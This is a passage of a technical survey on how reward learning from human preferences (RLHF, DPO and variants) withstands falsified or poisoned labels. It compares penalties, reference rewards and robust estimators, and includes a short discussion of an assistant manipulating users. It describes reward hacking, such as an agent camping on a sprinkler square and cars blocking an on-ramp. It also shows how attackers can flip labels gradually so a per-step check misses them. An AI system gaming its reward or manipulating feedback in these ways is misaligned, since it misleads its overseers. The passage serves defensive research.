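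The coverage coefficient $C^\pi$ is 1 for the reference policy and $1/p$ for a policy that always gives one response, where $p$ is that response's probability under the reference policy. In the example, $C^\pi$ is 2 for the policy that always gives the safe answer, so the reward's average error on that policy is at most 0.045. For the policy that training produced, $C^\pi$ is about 1,830 and the upper bound on the average error is 1.35, which is more than the whole range of rewards.

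### Charging more for rare responses

The quantity $C^\pi - 1$ is the chi-squared divergence of $\pi$ from the reference policy, written $\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$. It measures how well accuracy on the data carries over to a new policy, so it is a natural penalty. KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities, while chi-squared grows with the ratio itself. Moving half of a policy's probability onto a one-in-a-million response gives a KL divergence of 6.2, a penalty of only 0.62 points of reward at $\beta = 0.1$, but a chi-squared divergence of about 250,000.

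Huang and colleagues build this into DPO by replacing the logarithm of the probability ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the KL-penalised policy can make a response up to 22,026 times as likely as before, while the new penalty limits this to about 11 times. In the four-answer example at $\beta = 0.05$, the worthless answer's share falls from 96% to 0.5%, and the regret is 0.003. They prove that their method's regret against any policy is of order $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ is that policy's own coverage coefficient, whereas guarantees for ordinary DPO depend on the worst-covered policy. The best $\beta$ still depends on coverage the designer may not know, and the constant in the regret bound grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

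A related theorem applies to any flawed reward, whether learned or hand-written. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the behaviour of the reference policy. Let $q > 0$ be the correlation, and let $G_{\text{true}}$ and $G_{\text{proxy}}$ be a new policy's gains over the reference policy, each in standard deviations of its own reward. Then

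$$G_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{q}\Big(G_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-q^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})}\Big).$$

In standard units, the proxy equals $q$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-q^2}$ times an error uncorrelated with the true reward. Moving to a new policy can change the average error by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Subtracting this worst case from the proxy's gain and dividing by $q$ gives the result. With a correlation of 0.9 and a divergence of 1, a proxy gain of 0.8 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.40, but a proxy gain below 0.44 does not guarantee any.

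The theorem guarantees an improvement only when the right-hand side is positive, and Laidlaw and colleagues show that this is hard to ensure in advance. High correlation may not help if it comes from differences between prompts. A proxy that scores easy questions high and hard ones low can correlate well with the true reward and still score the worse answer higher on every question. An attack on responses that the reference policy seldom gives would also barely lower the correlation.

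For systems that act over many steps, the divergence in the theorem covers both the situations a policy reaches and the actions it takes. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy can stay close to the reference policy at every dose and still drive a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in such settings, almost no penalty based only on action probabilities can guarantee a gain in true reward. For a chatbot that gives one response, the two kinds of penalty are the same.

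They trained policies on flawed rewards and scored them on a separate true reward. In the language-model test, a larger reward model served as the true reward. Higher scores are better, and the traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
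| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

Without a penalty, every policy did worse than the reference policy. Each result with a penalty uses the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward, which a real designer could not measure. In the language-model test, the chi-squared penalty did only slightly better than the KL penalty.

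Huang and colleagues also found little difference at a well-chosen setting. They trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4o compare its summaries with a baseline. At $\beta = 0.05$, after one pass through the data, their method won 56.5% of comparisons and DPO won 55.8%. After four passes, the figures were 48.0% and 38.0%. At $\beta = 0.005$ and four passes, they were 51.6% and 0.5%. The method's main practical benefit appears to be that it tolerates a badly chosen $\beta$ or overlong training. Neither set of experiments included falsified comparisons, so both test resistance to ordinary reward errors rather than to an attacker.

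### Does staying close prevent improvement?

A KL penalty limits how much a policy can improve on its reference, but the loss in reward is bounded. Always giving the best response, which has probability $p$ under the reference policy, would incur a penalty of $\beta\ln(1/p)$. The penalised policy does at least as well on the full objective, so its average reward is at most $\beta\ln(1/p)$ below the maximum. At $\beta = 0.1$, this bound is 0.46 if the reference policy gives the best response 1% of the time, and 1.38 if it gives it once in a million times. The reward for a rare harmful response had to offset the same quantity, because the penalty depends on how likely a response is, not on whether it is good.

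Chi-squared penalties are more restrictive here. If a response's probability can rise by at most a factor of 11, a one-in-a-million response can reach only about one in 90,000, however good it is. Huang and colleagues argue that the data could not have identified such a response, since learning its value would take on the order of a million comparisons. Their argument is convincing if each response's reward has to be learned separately. In a linear model, though, comparisons between common responses can determine the weights of every feature, and so the reward of a response nobody has seen. A trusted reference reward might also identify such a response. In those cases the penalty prevents an improvement that the designer had good reason to expect.

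The experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues show both outcomes. With the chi-squared penalty, the policies achieved 84% of the improvement gained by training on the true reward in traffic control and 86% in glucose control, but only 11% in the pandemic simulation. The pandemic proxy left out the political cost of restrictions, so part of the shortfall may come from the proxy rather than the penalty.

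A developer can loosen the limit by collecting new comparisons on the improved policy's answers and making that policy the next reference. This improves coverage of the answers the model now gives, but each round gives an attacker another chance to insert false labels. If false labels can multiply the odds of a harmful answer by 2.72 in one round, three rounds could multiply them by about 20.

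## The reference reward: where it comes from, and what if it is wrong

The influence bound limits how far false labels can move the estimate. It holds for any reference reward that the data cannot affect, even a harmful one, so it is a safety bound only if the designer has a separate reason to believe that rewards near the reference are safe.

### What trusting a reference involves

A designer who trusts a reference reward assumes that it was settled before the preference data arrived, that the manipulator cannot alter it, and that any reward close to it leads to acceptable behaviour. The proof of the influence bound requires only that the reference be independent of the data and of the manipulator.

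The reference can easily lose its independence from the attack. If an attack also moves the reference by a distance $\delta$, the estimate can move by a further $\lambda\delta/(\mu+\lambda)$, which is nearly all of $\delta$ where the data provide little information. In their defence experiments, Yang and colleagues could fit the reference to clean labels, but a defender who receives the data only after the attack has no clean labels. If that defender fitted both the reference and the final estimate to the altered labels, each with a penalty of 0.001, the limits for the two fits would add up, making the guarantee twice as loose.

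The safety guarantee requires every reward within some distance $S$ of the reference to be acceptable. Even if an attacker chooses every label, the estimate stays within $B/\lambda$ of the reference, so a penalty $\lambda$ of at least $B/S$ guarantees an acceptable result. With a weaker penalty, the guarantee also depends on the honest data, because the clean estimate must lie inside the acceptable region by a margin of at least $\epsilon B/\lambda$. How large $S$ can be depends partly on the KL temperature, because at a low temperature small changes in reward can change behaviour a great deal.

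### The same attack with three references

In the earlier example, 80% of people prefer the better of two responses, so the true reward gap is 1.386. An attacker flips 10% of all labels. With $\lambda = 1$, the influence bound is 0.1 for any reference reward.

| Reference | Clean estimate | After 10% flipped | Movement | Final distance from truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.227 | 1.142 | 0.085 | 0.244 |
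| 0 | 0.240 | 0.160 | 0.080 | 1.226 |
| −1 | −0.563 | −0.644 | 0.081 | 2.031 |

The movement is almost the same in every row, but the final error differs by a factor of eight. Without a penalty, the attacked estimate would be 0.847, an error of 0.539. The penalty improves on this only if the reference lies between about 0.85 and 2.10, so the designer must already know the true value fairly well. Even with the good reference, the estimate that combines it with the attacked data is further from the truth than the reference alone, which has an error of 0.186.

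The reference of −1 favours the worse response, and honest labels cannot overrule it. The estimate is positive only if the share $p$ of labels favouring the better response satisfies

$$p > \tfrac12 - \lambda\,\theta_{\text{ref}} .$$

Correcting the ranking here would require $p > 1.5$, so it stays wrong even if everyone agrees. With a reference of 1.2, the condition holds for every possible $p$, so no attack can reverse the ranking.

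On a rare topic, even a much weaker penalty can make a wrong ranking impossible to correct. If a share $q$ of the comparisons concern the topic and their feature difference has length 1, honest labels can overturn a negative reference only if

$$q\big(p - \tfrac12\big) > \lambda\,|\theta_{\text{ref}}| .$$

When $\lambda = 0.01$, the reference reward is −0.5 and a topic makes up 1% of the data, even unanimous labels can't correct the reference. Collecting more data in the same proportions doesn't help if $\lambda$ stays fixed, but raising the topic's share to 2% lets any majority above 75% correct it.

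### A neutral zero

The simplest reference gives every response a reward of zero, and an attacker who can alter only comparisons cannot change it. The theorems on manipulated data by Fageot and colleagues and by Nika and colleagues use this reference.

Setting the reference reward to zero means trusting the reference policy. Nika and colleagues assume that the attacker knows this policy but cannot alter it. In practice, someone could have tampered with the example answers used to train it. A zero reference reward also treats dangerous and harmless answers as equally good until the comparisons distinguish them. On a topic with few honest comparisons, an attacker therefore has to overcome only a pull toward equal rewards.

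### A hand-written reward, repaired by preferences

A designer who can roughly describe the goal may write a reward by hand and use preferences to correct it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) calls its version Preference-Based Reward Repair. The final reward is the hand-written one plus a correction $g$, which a neural network learns from comparisons between trajectories (complete records of an agent's behaviour).

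Their tests show why it is risky to assume that a plausible hand-written reward is safe. In a traffic simulation, the reward is the average speed of all vehicles, and the self-driving cars learn to block the on-ramp so that traffic already on the highway moves fast. In a small grid world, an agent should water tomatoes, but from the sprinkler's square dry tomatoes look watered, and the reward counts them. The agent therefore goes to the sprinkler and stays there. The reward is wrong about only that square, so a reward can be accurate almost everywhere and still produce useless behaviour.

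The repair method adds two penalties to the usual preference loss. Let $D^+$ be the comparisons in which the hand-written reward ranks the winner $\tau_w$ above the loser $\tau_l$, and $D^-$ those in which it does not. With binary labels, the penalties are

$$\frac{\lambda_1}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\big[g(\tau_w)^2 + g(\tau_l)^2\big] \;+\; \frac{\lambda_2}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-} g(\tau_w)^2 .$$

The penalties discourage any correction where the original ranking was right. Where it was wrong, they discourage raising the winner's reward but allow lowering the loser's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose this asymmetry because in most known cases of reward hacking, the reward for bad behaviour is too high.

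Both penalties weaken as data accumulate, because their weights equal 10 divided by the number of comparisons in $D^+$. In the traffic and tomato tests, each round added 361 comparisons. If the hand-written reward ranked half of them correctly, the weight would be about 0.055 after one round and 0.0055 after ten. This decay allows honest data to correct a bad starting reward, but protection against a fixed share of hostile labels requires a penalty whose influence does not shrink as the dataset grows.

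The method worked well with simulated honest labels. Across four simulations and nine random seeds, no alternative significantly outperformed it once feedback had begun. It significantly outperformed every alternative in at least one round in each simulation except traffic control. It still did well when the reference reward scored good behaviour too low, although it then needed more comparisons in the tomato test. It did not reach near-optimal performance when the reference reward was a random neural network, so the reference has to contain some information about the goal.

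The theorems in the paper assume honest labels. One bounds the method's total shortfall over time when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Another shows that once the agent's policy stops changing, it performs at least as well as the reference policy, which supplies the other half of each comparison. The proof requires every comparison between the two policies to have a noiseless, correct label.

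An attacker could also use false labels to exploit how the penalties divide the data. Suppose the hand-written reward correctly ranks a good trajectory above a bad one. Flipping the label moves the pair from $D^+$ to $D^-$ and removes the penalty on lowering the good trajectory's reward. If the hand-written reward ranks the pair incorrectly, flipping the correct label moves the pair into $D^+$, where the penalties discourage correcting the mistake. An attacker who benefits from a flaw in the hand-written reward could therefore preserve the flaw by making labels agree with that reward.

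The reference reward can block improvement even when every labeler is honest. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues construct a case in which one repair produces a policy that is better than the reference policy but not the best. Every further comparison agrees with the hand-written reward, so the method stops correcting it and never finds the best policy. A version with extra exploration is meant to handle such cases, but the main experiments did not use it.

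### A prior with a capped correction

Cao and colleagues scale the prior reward in their residual reward models to a standard deviation of one and keep the learned correction between −1 and 1 at every step. For one type of prior, they had GPT-5 write five candidate reward functions from a description of the task and kept the one that ran best. For another, they inferred a reward from 50 demonstrations. In a button-pressing task, fine-tuning the inferred reward on preferences gave a 20% success rate, while keeping it as a fixed prior and learning a correction gave 100%.

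Cao and colleagues developed the method to reduce the need for human feedback and do not present it as a defence against attackers. Still, the cap guarantees, for neural networks as well as linear rewards, that no set of labels can move the reward for a single step more than one point from the prior. The difference in reward between two actions therefore stays within two points of the difference under the prior. Over 100 steps, though, the total reward can move by as much as 100 points.

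Unlike the influence bound, this limit doesn't shrink when the attacker has fewer labels. The method doesn't restrain a correction until it nears the cap, so a few false comparisons on a sparse topic could use the whole permitted range. If the prior wrongly puts one action more than two points above another, no amount of honest feedback can reverse that ranking. Cao and colleagues report that the method worked even with reversed priors. This is possible because most of the prior's gaps are probably small enough, at the scale they use, for the correction to reverse.

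### A learned reward as the target

Another possible reference is a reward model that the developer trains separately. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, train a policy so that its implicit reward matches that of such a model. For two responses to the same prompt, the loss is

$$\left(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \beta\log\frac{\rho_\theta(x,y_1)}{\rho_\theta(x,y_2)}\right)^2 ,$$

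where $\rho_\theta$ is again the ratio of the trained policy's probability to the reference policy's.

Fisch and colleagues prove that if no response appears in more than one comparison and the policy is flexible enough, the best DPO solutions drive the losing responses' probabilities to zero but barely constrain where that probability goes. Nearly all of it can end up on responses that are not in the data. A finite target reward prevents this by specifying how large the gap between the two responses in each comparison should be.

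A manipulator can still influence the target, because Fisch and colleagues train it on the same preference data. With exact distillation, if false labels can move the target's gaps by at most $w$, they can move the policy's implicit gaps by at most $w$ too. The influence bound would therefore carry over to the policy if the target were the penalised linear reward, but an ordinary reward model has no such bound.

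Fisch and colleagues also use several reward models and train the policy to improve as much as possible under the least favourable one. If at least one model is accurate, a good worst-case score implies a good true score. That assumption is reasonable when the models make different mistakes, but false labels in their shared data can cause the same errors in all of them. In the experiments, this pessimistic version did much better than DPO when the preference data were biased and about as well when they were not. The bias was a shift in the kind of data collected, so the results do not show how well the method would work against someone choosing labels to defeat it.

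Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build pessimism into a single reward model. They look for a reward that predicts the recorded preferences well but scores the policy that would exploit it as low as possible relative to a reference policy. When they sampled several summaries of each Reddit post and kept the one with the highest reward, the chosen summary beat the human-written one 39.2% of the time with the pessimistic reward, up from 32.0% with the ordinary one. Their guarantee assumes honest Bradley-Terry labels. Pessimism lowers the reward where the data leave it uncertain, but the model must still fit its labels, so if enough false comparisons favour a harmful answer, pessimism can lower that answer's score only slightly.

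### Assuming that people share values

A prior can also come from other people's preferences. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, an informal summary of research, proposes a shared value prior, which assumes that all humans have similar rewards. In its example, two people each have an AI assistant that learns its own user's preferences about vaccine production. One assistant could poison the other user so that the other assistant receives no feedback. But if it assumes that both users want similar things, the other user's feedback is useful evidence about its own goal, which gives it a reason not to poison that user.

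The proposal is meant to reduce the incentive to manipulate people, but it does not limit the effect of manipulation. In a reward estimator, it could spread the damage from one person's data to other people's estimates. Suppose each person's estimate lies halfway between their own data and the average of ten people's data. An attacker who shifts one person's data by ten points shifts the average by one point and everyone else's estimate by half a point.

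The summary acknowledges that the assumption may be false. It also notes that an assistant gains less from watching people as it becomes more certain of its goal, so the incentive to manipulate them can return.

It does include a negative theorem about manipulation. If a manipulator can make a person behave in any way, and doesn't care which preferences lead to which behaviour, an observer can learn nothing about that person's preferences from what they do. This holds whenever such manipulation is possible and the observer cannot tell whether it happened. In this extreme case, the quality of the result depends entirely on the reference.

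### Moving the reference between rounds

A designer who worries about a bad reference could update it, using the estimate from each round of training as the reference for the next. Let $\Delta_t$ be the distance between the attacked and clean estimates after $t$ rounds, and let $a = \epsilon B$ be the largest tilt the attacker can apply in each round. The attacked run begins each round with a displaced reference, so

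$$\Delta_{t+1} \le \frac{a + \lambda\Delta_t}{\mu+\lambda}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \Delta_t \le \frac{a}{\mu}\left[1 - \left(\frac{\lambda}{\mu+\lambda}\right)^t\right].$$

As the rounds continue, this limit approaches $a/\mu$, the limit with no penalty. With $a = 0.1$, $\lambda = 1$ and $\mu = 0.2$, it rises from 0.083 after one round to 0.42 after ten. In a direction where the data have no curvature, the limit grows by $a/\lambda$ every round.

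Small updates to the reference can eventually reverse a ranking that a fixed reference would have preserved. Suppose the good reference is 1.2, $\lambda = 1$, and the attacker flips 40% of the labels in every round, so that only 40% favour the better response. The estimate is 0.89 in every round if the reference is fixed, but if the reference is updated each round, the estimate falls to 0.89, 0.64, 0.43, 0.26, 0.13 and 0.03, then becomes negative in the seventh round. No single round moves it by more than 0.31, so a check on the size of each step could miss the change.

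Updating the reference after each round also lets honest data correct a wrong reference. With a reference of −1 and clean labels, the estimate is −0.56 after one round and −0.21 after two, and the better response moves ahead in the third. Updating turns the penalty into a limit on how fast the estimate can change, which helps if somebody is likely to discover the attack within a few rounds.

Reward repair avoids this kind of drift because it keeps the original hand-written reward and relearns the correction to it from all the data in each round. However, its penalties weaken, so the original reward still constrains the result less. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried replacing the reference policy after each round in two competing methods. This brought no substantial improvement, but they tested it only with honest labels, so the results don't show whether the updates made an attack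 easier.

A designer can limit the total drift by adding a second, permanent penalty of strength $\lambda_0$ toward the original reference. The distance between the attacked and clean estimates is then at most $a/(\mu+\lambda_0)$ after any number of rounds. With $\lambda_0 = 0.5$, the 40% attack on the reference of 1.2 lowers the estimate to 0.67 and no further. But if the original reference was −1, the same penalty holds the estimate from honest data at −0.27, and the ranking stays wrong.

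## Guarantees that rely on honest data instead of a reference

A designer without a trustworthy reference reward can rely on the data instead. This approach assumes that most comparisons are honest, honest answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the comparisons cover the behaviour that matters. Under these assumptions, the theorems bound the estimate's total error, measured as its distance from the true weights $\theta^*$, whereas the influence bound limits only how far false labels can move the estimate.

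### What an ordinary fit already guarantees

Against label flips, ordinary logistic regression has a guarantee of this kind if the designer caps the length of the weights. The cap keeps every reward gap within a limited range, and within that range the logistic function has some smallest slope $\gamma$. Let $\xi$ be the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $v_i v_i^\top$. If $\xi$ is positive, the data contain information in every direction, which theorists call uniform coverage. The data loss then has curvature of at least $\gamma\xi$, and the argument behind the influence bound works with $\gamma\xi$ in place of $\lambda$. For feature differences of length at most 1, Zhou and colleagues prove an error of order

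$$\frac{1}{\gamma\xi}\left(\epsilon + \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right),$$

ignoring logarithms. More data removes the second term but not the first.

The factor in front can be very large. $1/\gamma$ is 9.5 if gaps are capped at two points and 150 if they are capped at five. The eigenvalues sum to at most 1, so with $d$ features $\xi$ cannot exceed $1/d$. With 384 features, a two-point cap and 1% of labels flipped, $\epsilon/(\gamma\xi)$ is at least 37, far above the maximum distance of 4 between any two permitted sets of weights. With ten features and the same cap and flip rate, it can be as low as 0.95.

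Without uniform coverage, a guarantee is still possible for the average error over the comparisons in the dataset. Flips affect the fit only through the $\epsilon n$ comparisons whose labels changed. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, their combined pull is at most $\sqrt\epsilon$ times the root-mean-square error in the reward gaps. The curvature in this measure is at least $\gamma$, so flips add at most

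$$\frac{\sqrt\epsilon}{\gamma}$$

to the root-mean-square error. In the example above, that is 0.95 for any number of features. But it is an average, and the error may be concentrated on the topic where the attacker flipped the labels.

The first bound limits the weights more tightly only when $\epsilon$ is smaller than $\xi$. When $\epsilon$ is larger, the attacker may control every comparison that provides much information about the worst-covered direction.

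### Discarding labels that fit badly

Mandal and colleagues assume the attacker can rewrite the options as well as the label. They estimate the spread of the feature differences with a method that tolerates outliers, then rescale the features and filter out suspicious records. They then fit the reward by trimmed maximum likelihood. This method keeps the share $1-\epsilon$ of comparisons whose labels are most probable under the current reward, refits the reward to those comparisons, and repeats until the likelihood barely improves. Unlike this method, the trimming rule of Yang and colleagues ignores the labels.

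With uniform coverage, a reinforcement learning method that tolerates corrupted data can then optimise the fitted reward directly. With weaker coverage, Mandal and colleagues form a set of plausible rewards around the estimate and look for the policy that does best relative to a reference policy under the least favourable of them. The table shows how the loss in true reward depends on the corruption fraction, omitting other factors.

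| Coverage condition | Dependence on $\epsilon$ | At 1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data vary in every direction | $\epsilon\, e^{\sqrt{\ln(1/\epsilon)}}$ | 0.086 | 0.0021 |
| Data vary wherever the target policy differs from the comparison policy | $\epsilon^{1/4}$ | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| The target policy's average features avoid poorly covered directions | $\sqrt\epsilon$ | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The difference between the last two rows comes partly from the algorithm. Finding the least favourable reward requires the slope of the best achievable value with respect to the reward weights. The first algorithm has access only to the value, so it estimates this slope by trying randomly perturbed rewards, which magnifies errors. The second uses a new reinforcement learning method that also returns the average features of its policy, and those features are the slope. The number of times the algorithm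 must solve the planning problem falls from order $1/\epsilon^3$ to order $1/\epsilon$.

These results describe how errors scale and are too loose to certify a real system. The bound in the last row has a factor of $d^{3/2}$, which is about 7,500 for 384 features. The theorem for uniform coverage also requires $\xi \ge 5\epsilon$. In a one-step problem with 384-dimensional feature vectors of length at most 1, this means the theorem doesn't apply to corruption above about 0.2%. Zhou and colleagues found that the theorem's proof had left out a factor of $1/\gamma$. The current version has a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the feature vectors.

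*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to several agents with separate rewards. The paper measures how much any agent could gain by changing only its own policy. With uniform coverage, this gain is of order $\epsilon^{1-o(1)}$, or nearly proportional to $\epsilon$. It is of order $\sqrt\epsilon$ if the data cover only an equilibrium and each agent's departures from it.

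### A correction for each suspect label

A designer can also keep a suspect label and fit an extra number that explains it away. In Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, this method is called R³M. It gives each comparison its own correction $\delta_i$, so that the probability of the recorded label becomes

$$\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i}) + \delta_i\big),$$

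and adds $\lambda_c|\delta_i|$ to the loss for that comparison. Penalising the absolute size sets many corrections to exactly zero. For a given reward, the best correction is

$$\delta_i = \max\Big\{\ln\big(1/\lambda_c - 1\big) - \big[r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big],\; 0\Big\}.$$

With $\lambda_c = 0.3$, for example, a correction appears whenever the recorded winner leads by less than 0.85 points. Substituting the formula back into the loss gives a corrected loss whose slope never exceeds $\lambda_c$, whereas the slope of the ordinary loss approaches 1 as a label becomes less plausible. A false label therefore has less influence on the learned reward.

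The earlier example with one reward gap shows the effect of both methods. The better response wins 90 of 100 honest comparisons, so the true gap is 2.20. The trimmed fit discards 20 labels. The last two rows use the penalty toward a reference, with $\lambda = 1$.

| Method | Clean data | 20 wins reversed | 60 wins reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fit | 2.20 | 0.85 | −0.85 |
| Trimmed fit | at the cap | 1.95 | −1.95 |
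| Corrections, $\lambda_c = 0.3$ | 3.37 | 1.91 | −1.91 |
| Reference of 2 | 2.02 | 1.84 | 1.48 |
| Reference of −2 | −1.31 | −1.48 | −1.84 |

Trimming and corrections restore most of the gap that 20 reversals remove. However, they would give the same results if nobody had tampered with the data and people preferred the better response only 70% of the time. Both methods treat minority answers as suspect, so on clean data they exaggerate the majority's preference. When most labels are false, they suppress the honest ones and give a less accurate result than the ordinary fit. False labels are easier to detect in large datasets than in this example, because different comparisons share features, so a label can be checked against honest answers to other comparisons.

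Bukharin and colleagues prove a guarantee for a finite set of prompts and responses, each with its own reward. If $s$ labels have distorted probabilities, the mean squared error in the reward gaps is at most of order

$$\frac{s + \text{number of rewards}}{n}.$$

The error vanishes with more data if $s$ grows more slowly than $n$. With a fixed share $\epsilon$ of distorted labels, the root-mean-square error stays of order $\sqrt\epsilon$.

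This theorem gives no evidence that the corrections help, because it sets the penalty so high (equivalent to $\lambda_c = 1$) that every correction is zero. Raising a correction would always increase the penalty by more than it reduced the logistic loss, whose slope is below 1. The estimator is therefore the ordinary capped fit, and its guarantee matches the $\sqrt\epsilon$ bound above. The evidence for corrections comes from experiments, where they did better than standard RLHF in three simulated robot tasks with noisy, short-sighted or irrational annotators, and better than DPO in dialogue and summarisation with Llama-2 7B. None of the labelling errors in these experiments came from an attacker who chose labels to do the most damage.

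### Corrections, pessimism and length together

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO*, add these corrections to DPO along with two other terms. One trains the policy to imitate the recorded winners, which discourages responses that the data do not cover, and the other penalises length. They also repair the label model in R³M, where the probabilities of the two labels did not sum to one. With equal rewards and $\delta_i = 1$, for instance, each label had a probability of 73%.

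Let $S$ be the total size of the true distortions. Under a coverage condition, the policy's shortfall on a length-penalised objective is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{S + \text{complexity of the reward class}}{n}},$$

multiplied by factors for coverage and for the range of the rewards. If $S$ grows only as $\log n$, the shortfall vanishes at nearly the usual rate. If the attacker distorts a fixed share of labels, it does not vanish.

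The corrections are again zero at every setting the theorem permits. The theorem assumes rewards between 0 and $R$ and requires $\lambda_c$ to be at least $\sigma(R)$. A correction would then appear only if the recorded winner trailed by more than $R$, which is impossible with rewards in that range. The theorem therefore shows that DPO with the imitation and length terms tolerates a small total distortion, but not whether corrections improve on this. Both this theorem and the one for R³M also require finite distortions, which excludes an attacker who reverses a label with certainty, because that would take an infinite distortion.

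In an experiment on about 7,000 ordinary comparisons, Chen and colleagues measured how often each trained model beat an early version of GPT-4, after adjusting for length. The full method won 7.6% of the time, the length penalty alone 7.3%, corrections alone 7.0%, plain DPO 6.3% and the imitation term alone 5.5%. These differences are small and come from ordinary data. Under an attack, the imitation term could do harm, because it also trains the model to imitate responses falsely marked as preferred.

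### Corruption before and after privatisation

Correcting for the random flips that protect annotators' privacy also magnifies any corruption that happens after them, as an earlier example showed. If each label flips with probability $q$, the factor is $c = 1/(1-2q)$. The theorems quantify this effect, shown here without the factors for reward range and policy coverage.

| Result | Corruption first | Privatisation first |
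|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, average reward error | $\sqrt\epsilon$ | $c\sqrt\epsilon$ |
| Zhou and colleagues, uniform coverage | $\epsilon/\xi$ | $c\,\epsilon/\xi$ |
| Weng and colleagues, loss in policy reward | $\epsilon$ | $c\,\epsilon$ |

In every case the random error is of order $c/\sqrt n$, and the learner can use the same procedure without knowing which came first. Zhou and colleagues also use the average error to derive guarantees for policies. Pessimistic RLHF needs good coverage only of the policy it is compared with, while their bound for DPO needs good coverage of every policy in the class because DPO makes no allowance for uncertainty.

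The last row comes from Weng, He and Zhou (2026), *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*. They analyse an existing version of Huang and colleagues' chi-squared DPO that uses squared error instead of the usual logarithmic loss. An earlier analysis of the same algorithm gave $\sqrt\epsilon$ and $\sqrt{c\,\epsilon}$. Both analyses cover general classes of policies, whereas the results in the first two rows assume linear rewards. Weng, He and Zhou explain that squared error is easier to handle because it is bounded, while the logarithmic loss is not. It is an open problem whether the logarithmic loss has a similar guarantee for general policies.

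The improvement from $\sqrt\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$ depends on assuming a weaker attacker. Weng and colleagues assume Huber contamination, in which the corrupted labels are chosen at random, so the probability of each answer can shift by at most $\epsilon$ on any topic. The attacker in Zhou and colleagues reads the dataset first and can concentrate all the corruption on one topic. Suppose that topic makes up 1% of the data and annotators agree unanimously on it. Reversing all of its labels changes the preference probability there by 1, so the root-mean-square change over the dataset is 0.1, or $\sqrt{0.01}$. A model flexible enough to treat the topic separately will learn that error. Under Huber contamination at the same rate, the root-mean-square change is at most 0.01.

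Weng and colleagues argue that their rates are the best possible, apart from a factor that depends on coverage and reward range. That factor is large because, for rewards between 0 and $R$, it includes $e^{2R}$, which is about 22,000 when $R = 5$.

### Weighting comparisons by uncertainty

The methods above learn from a fixed dataset. In online learning, a system acts, receives feedback and updates its policy over $T$ rounds, and the theorems bound its total regret. Many online methods are optimistic, meaning they choose the policy that scores best under the most favourable plausible reward, in order to explore options with little data. If the set of plausible rewards allows only for random noise, false labels can make it exclude the true reward, and the system may then keep choosing a bad policy.

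Uncertainty weighting reduces this risk. A false label moves the estimate most when its feature difference $v$ points in a direction with little earlier data. The learner measures this by

$$u = \sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v},$$

where $\Sigma$ summarises the weighted comparisons collected so far. It then reduces the weight of the new comparison so that the weight times $u$ stays below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, a comparison with $u = 1$ gets a weight of at most 0.1, and one with $u = 0.1$ can get full weight. Each flip therefore has a limited effect, and the learner can enlarge its set of plausible rewards to allow for all the flips in the budget. The learner fixes the weight before it sees the label, so an honest but unusual answer counts as much as a common one. Trimming and corrections lack this property.

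Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, study a learner that receives a label from each of $M$ sources in every round. Each source's preference probabilities may differ from the true ones by a total of at most $\omega$ over all rounds. Ignoring logarithms and factors for the size of the problem, they prove these results:

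| Learner | Regret | With $T = 10{,}000$, $M = 4$, $\omega = 50$ |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, in the worst case | at least $\max(\sqrt{T/M},\, \omega)$ | 50 |
| Their weighted method, with known dynamics | at most $\sqrt{T/M} + \omega$ | 100 |
| An unweighted optimistic method, in the worst case | at least $\min(\omega\sqrt T,\, T)$ | 5,000 |

The last row is for an unweighted method that also ignores $\omega$ when it forms its set of plausible rewards, so other unweighted methods may do better. Adding sources reduces random error, but once $\omega$ exceeds $\sqrt{T/M}$, it helps little in the worst case. If the system must also learn how its actions change the environment, the bound gains a term that adding sources of preference labels does not reduce.

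The proof that regret of order $\omega$ is unavoidable uses a choice between two actions. People slightly prefer one to a fixed baseline, with probability $1/2 + \omega/T$, and are indifferent between the other and the baseline. Every source answers by tossing a fair coin. The coin's probability differs from the true one by at most $\omega/T$ per round, so the sources stay within the budget, but their labels contain no information about which action is better. The learner chooses wrongly about half the time and loses about $\omega/2$ in total.

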